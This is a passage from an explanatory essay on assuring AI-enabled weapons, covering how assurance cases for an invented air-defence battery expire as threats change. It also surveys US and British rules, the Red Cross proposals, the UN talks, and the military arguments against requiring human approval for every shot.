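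The battery's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm. If the fallback is to hold fire, the enemy can trigger it before the real attack by sending cheap objects at odd speeds. If the fallback is to fire, the enemy may be able to make the battery waste its interceptors or shoot at a damaged friendly aircraft. Parnas had seen software cope with partial failures only when designers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions. A battery defending a city against a few missiles may meet some of them, but if an enemy causes many alarms at once, the failures are no longer independent and the spare capacity is used up.

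### Assurance cases that expire

Proofs, tests and monitors support different claims, and an *assurance case* combines them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. The main claim in its framework is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". For recognition software, that scope has to include the assumptions about the threat. Otherwise the case may look complete even though nobody has stated which enemy it covers.

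Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the US Defense Department's AI office, want the argument rechecked periodically or after particular events. Richard and colleagues similarly recommend giving each uncertain claim defined expiry conditions and someone responsible for it. The table applies this to the invented battery.

| Event | What expires | What may remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers change the tracking filter | Tracking tests, and proofs about the changed code | Proofs about a separate firing check that did not change |
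| Intelligence reports a missile at 900 m/s | The claim that the speed threshold catches every missile | Tests on older missiles, and the arithmetic and deadline proofs |
| The enemy begins to imitate navigation satellites | The claim that the weapon stays inside its area | Proofs about the authorisation check |
| Crews run the computer longer than planned | Any claim limited to shorter running times | Proofs that hold for every running time |

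An event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it, so the case also needs an expiry date. The earlier model of random enemy changes, arriving every *M* days on average, gives a rough way to set one. To keep the probability that no change has arrived at 80 per cent or more, the evidence must expire after 0.22 × *M* days, which is 27 days if *M* is 120. Most organisations could not repeat live firings that often, but they could review intelligence and recent recordings every month and repeat the firings only if the review found a reason to.

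The date gives less protection against an enemy that conceals a change. If the enemy tests only its old missile in view of foreign radars and keeps a new one in reserve, reviewers will find each month that the observations match the assumptions, and the defender will renew the case until the first attack. Reviewers can reduce this risk by also considering what the enemy could have built, but they can then support only a weaker claim.

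Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the frameworks. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials working on ten of these projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether their projects would be monitored continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small share of more than 300 projects. But an assurance case cannot be ended on time unless someone is responsible for monitoring the system.

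### American and British rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires the tests against adaptive adversaries described in the previous section. The 2023 version also has a rule close to the firing check above. A weapon should complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request an operator's input. Operators must also get clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

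The directive calls for regression tests after a software change, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has damaged critical safety features. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. The rule therefore allows for earlier evidence no longer applying because the enemy has changed, although officials still have to decide what counts as a substantial difference. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks with missiles or other objects are exempt from the senior review, so a battery like the one in the example might never go through it.

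Before the Department of Defense revised its autonomous weapons policy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* asked how the policy's weapons review should treat retrained machine-learning models. Retraining can change how a classifier labels every kind of target, even if its code stays the same. A full review after each retraining would make monthly updates impractical, but without any further review, a weapon could become very different from the version that officials approved.

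Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version of the directive did not radically change the 2012 policy and called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated version by early November. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that some Democrats in Congress feared the revision would weaken safety procedures and human involvement. The annual reviews could help with changing threats, but only if the reviewers keep the requirements for realistic countermeasures and retesting.

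Britain has no single equivalent of the directive. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable. A 2024 rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turned such principles into instructions for project teams. British safety standards have also long required a safety case, which is an assurance case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases mainly concern accidents, so an air-defence battery could have a sound one and still fail to recognise a new missile.

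### The Red Cross proposals and the UN talks

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to attack people. It proposed that states limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, limit the area, duration and scale of their use, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision.

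These proposals depend on recognition to very different degrees. Restricting a weapon to an hour's operation over empty sea limits the harm from a mistake even if the classifier is useless, as long as the clock and navigation work and the area really is empty. A rule that the weapon may attack only tanks works only as well as the software can recognise them. If the classifier labels a tractor "tank", the rule will not stop the weapon from destroying it. The demand for predictability is harder to apply. Engineers can calculate exactly what a fixed classifier will do with any given image, but they cannot predict its effects in battle without knowing which images the enemy and the surroundings will produce. A strict reading of the demand would rule out most trained classifiers on a changing battlefield, while a loose one might permit any weapon that had passed its tests.

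Governments negotiating at the UN in Geneva have moved away from this demand. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report based on The Washington Post, says the American and Russian delegations got several provisions removed from a draft on the last day of talks in September 2026. The deleted passages required systems to act "predictably" and "reliably", and required a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the closed meetings. The draft is not binding, and delegates were due to return to Geneva in November to decide whether to seek a formal mandate or treaty.

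Besides restoring the two adverbs, a useful rule would have to state which enemy the weapon must be reliable against, in which conditions and for how long, so that a developer knows what to demonstrate. The deleted human check is more specific, but it could fail as the Patriot crew's decision to fire at the Tornado did.

### The military case against tighter limits

Armed forces have serious reasons to resist some of these restrictions. Suppose 30 drones will reach a base within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one. One operator can approve six shots in that time, so approving all 30 would take five operators. The American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 makes this argument in general terms. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes its statement that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely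 autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and the Pentagon told reporters that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Retesting also delays improvements. Suppose 100 drones attack each month, the current software stops 60, and a new version would stop 80. If the new version works as expected, a two-month review would let through 40 more drones than using it immediately. But suppose immediate use carries a 10 per cent chance of a fault that cuts interceptions to 30 for the first month, after which crews switch back to the old version. On average, immediate use would still stop about 33 more drones over the two months than waiting. This estimate leaves out the risk to friendly aircraft, and a fault that made the software fire at them could easily make waiting the better choice.

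A counter-drone memo that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 is based on this reasoning. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials should grant conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Time-limited approvals are compatible with evidence that goes out of date. The memo also forbids a repeat safety review of the same system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". This rule fits the problem well if officials count a change in the enemy's drones as material. If they count only changes to the weapon, an approval may remain in force after the threat assumptions used in the tests no longer hold.

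The case against requiring human approval for every shot is strongest in defence against missiles and drones in an area without friendly aircraft or civilians. Commanders can set the area and period in advance there, and a small program, proved correct, can enforce those limits without slowing any shot. Limiting fire to listed types of target carries more risk, because a battery allowed to fire only at known missiles could not stop a new type. Near an airport, commanders may still have good reason to accept that risk or to require an operator's approval, since a friendly aircraft could fit the software's description of an enemy missile, as the Tornado did.
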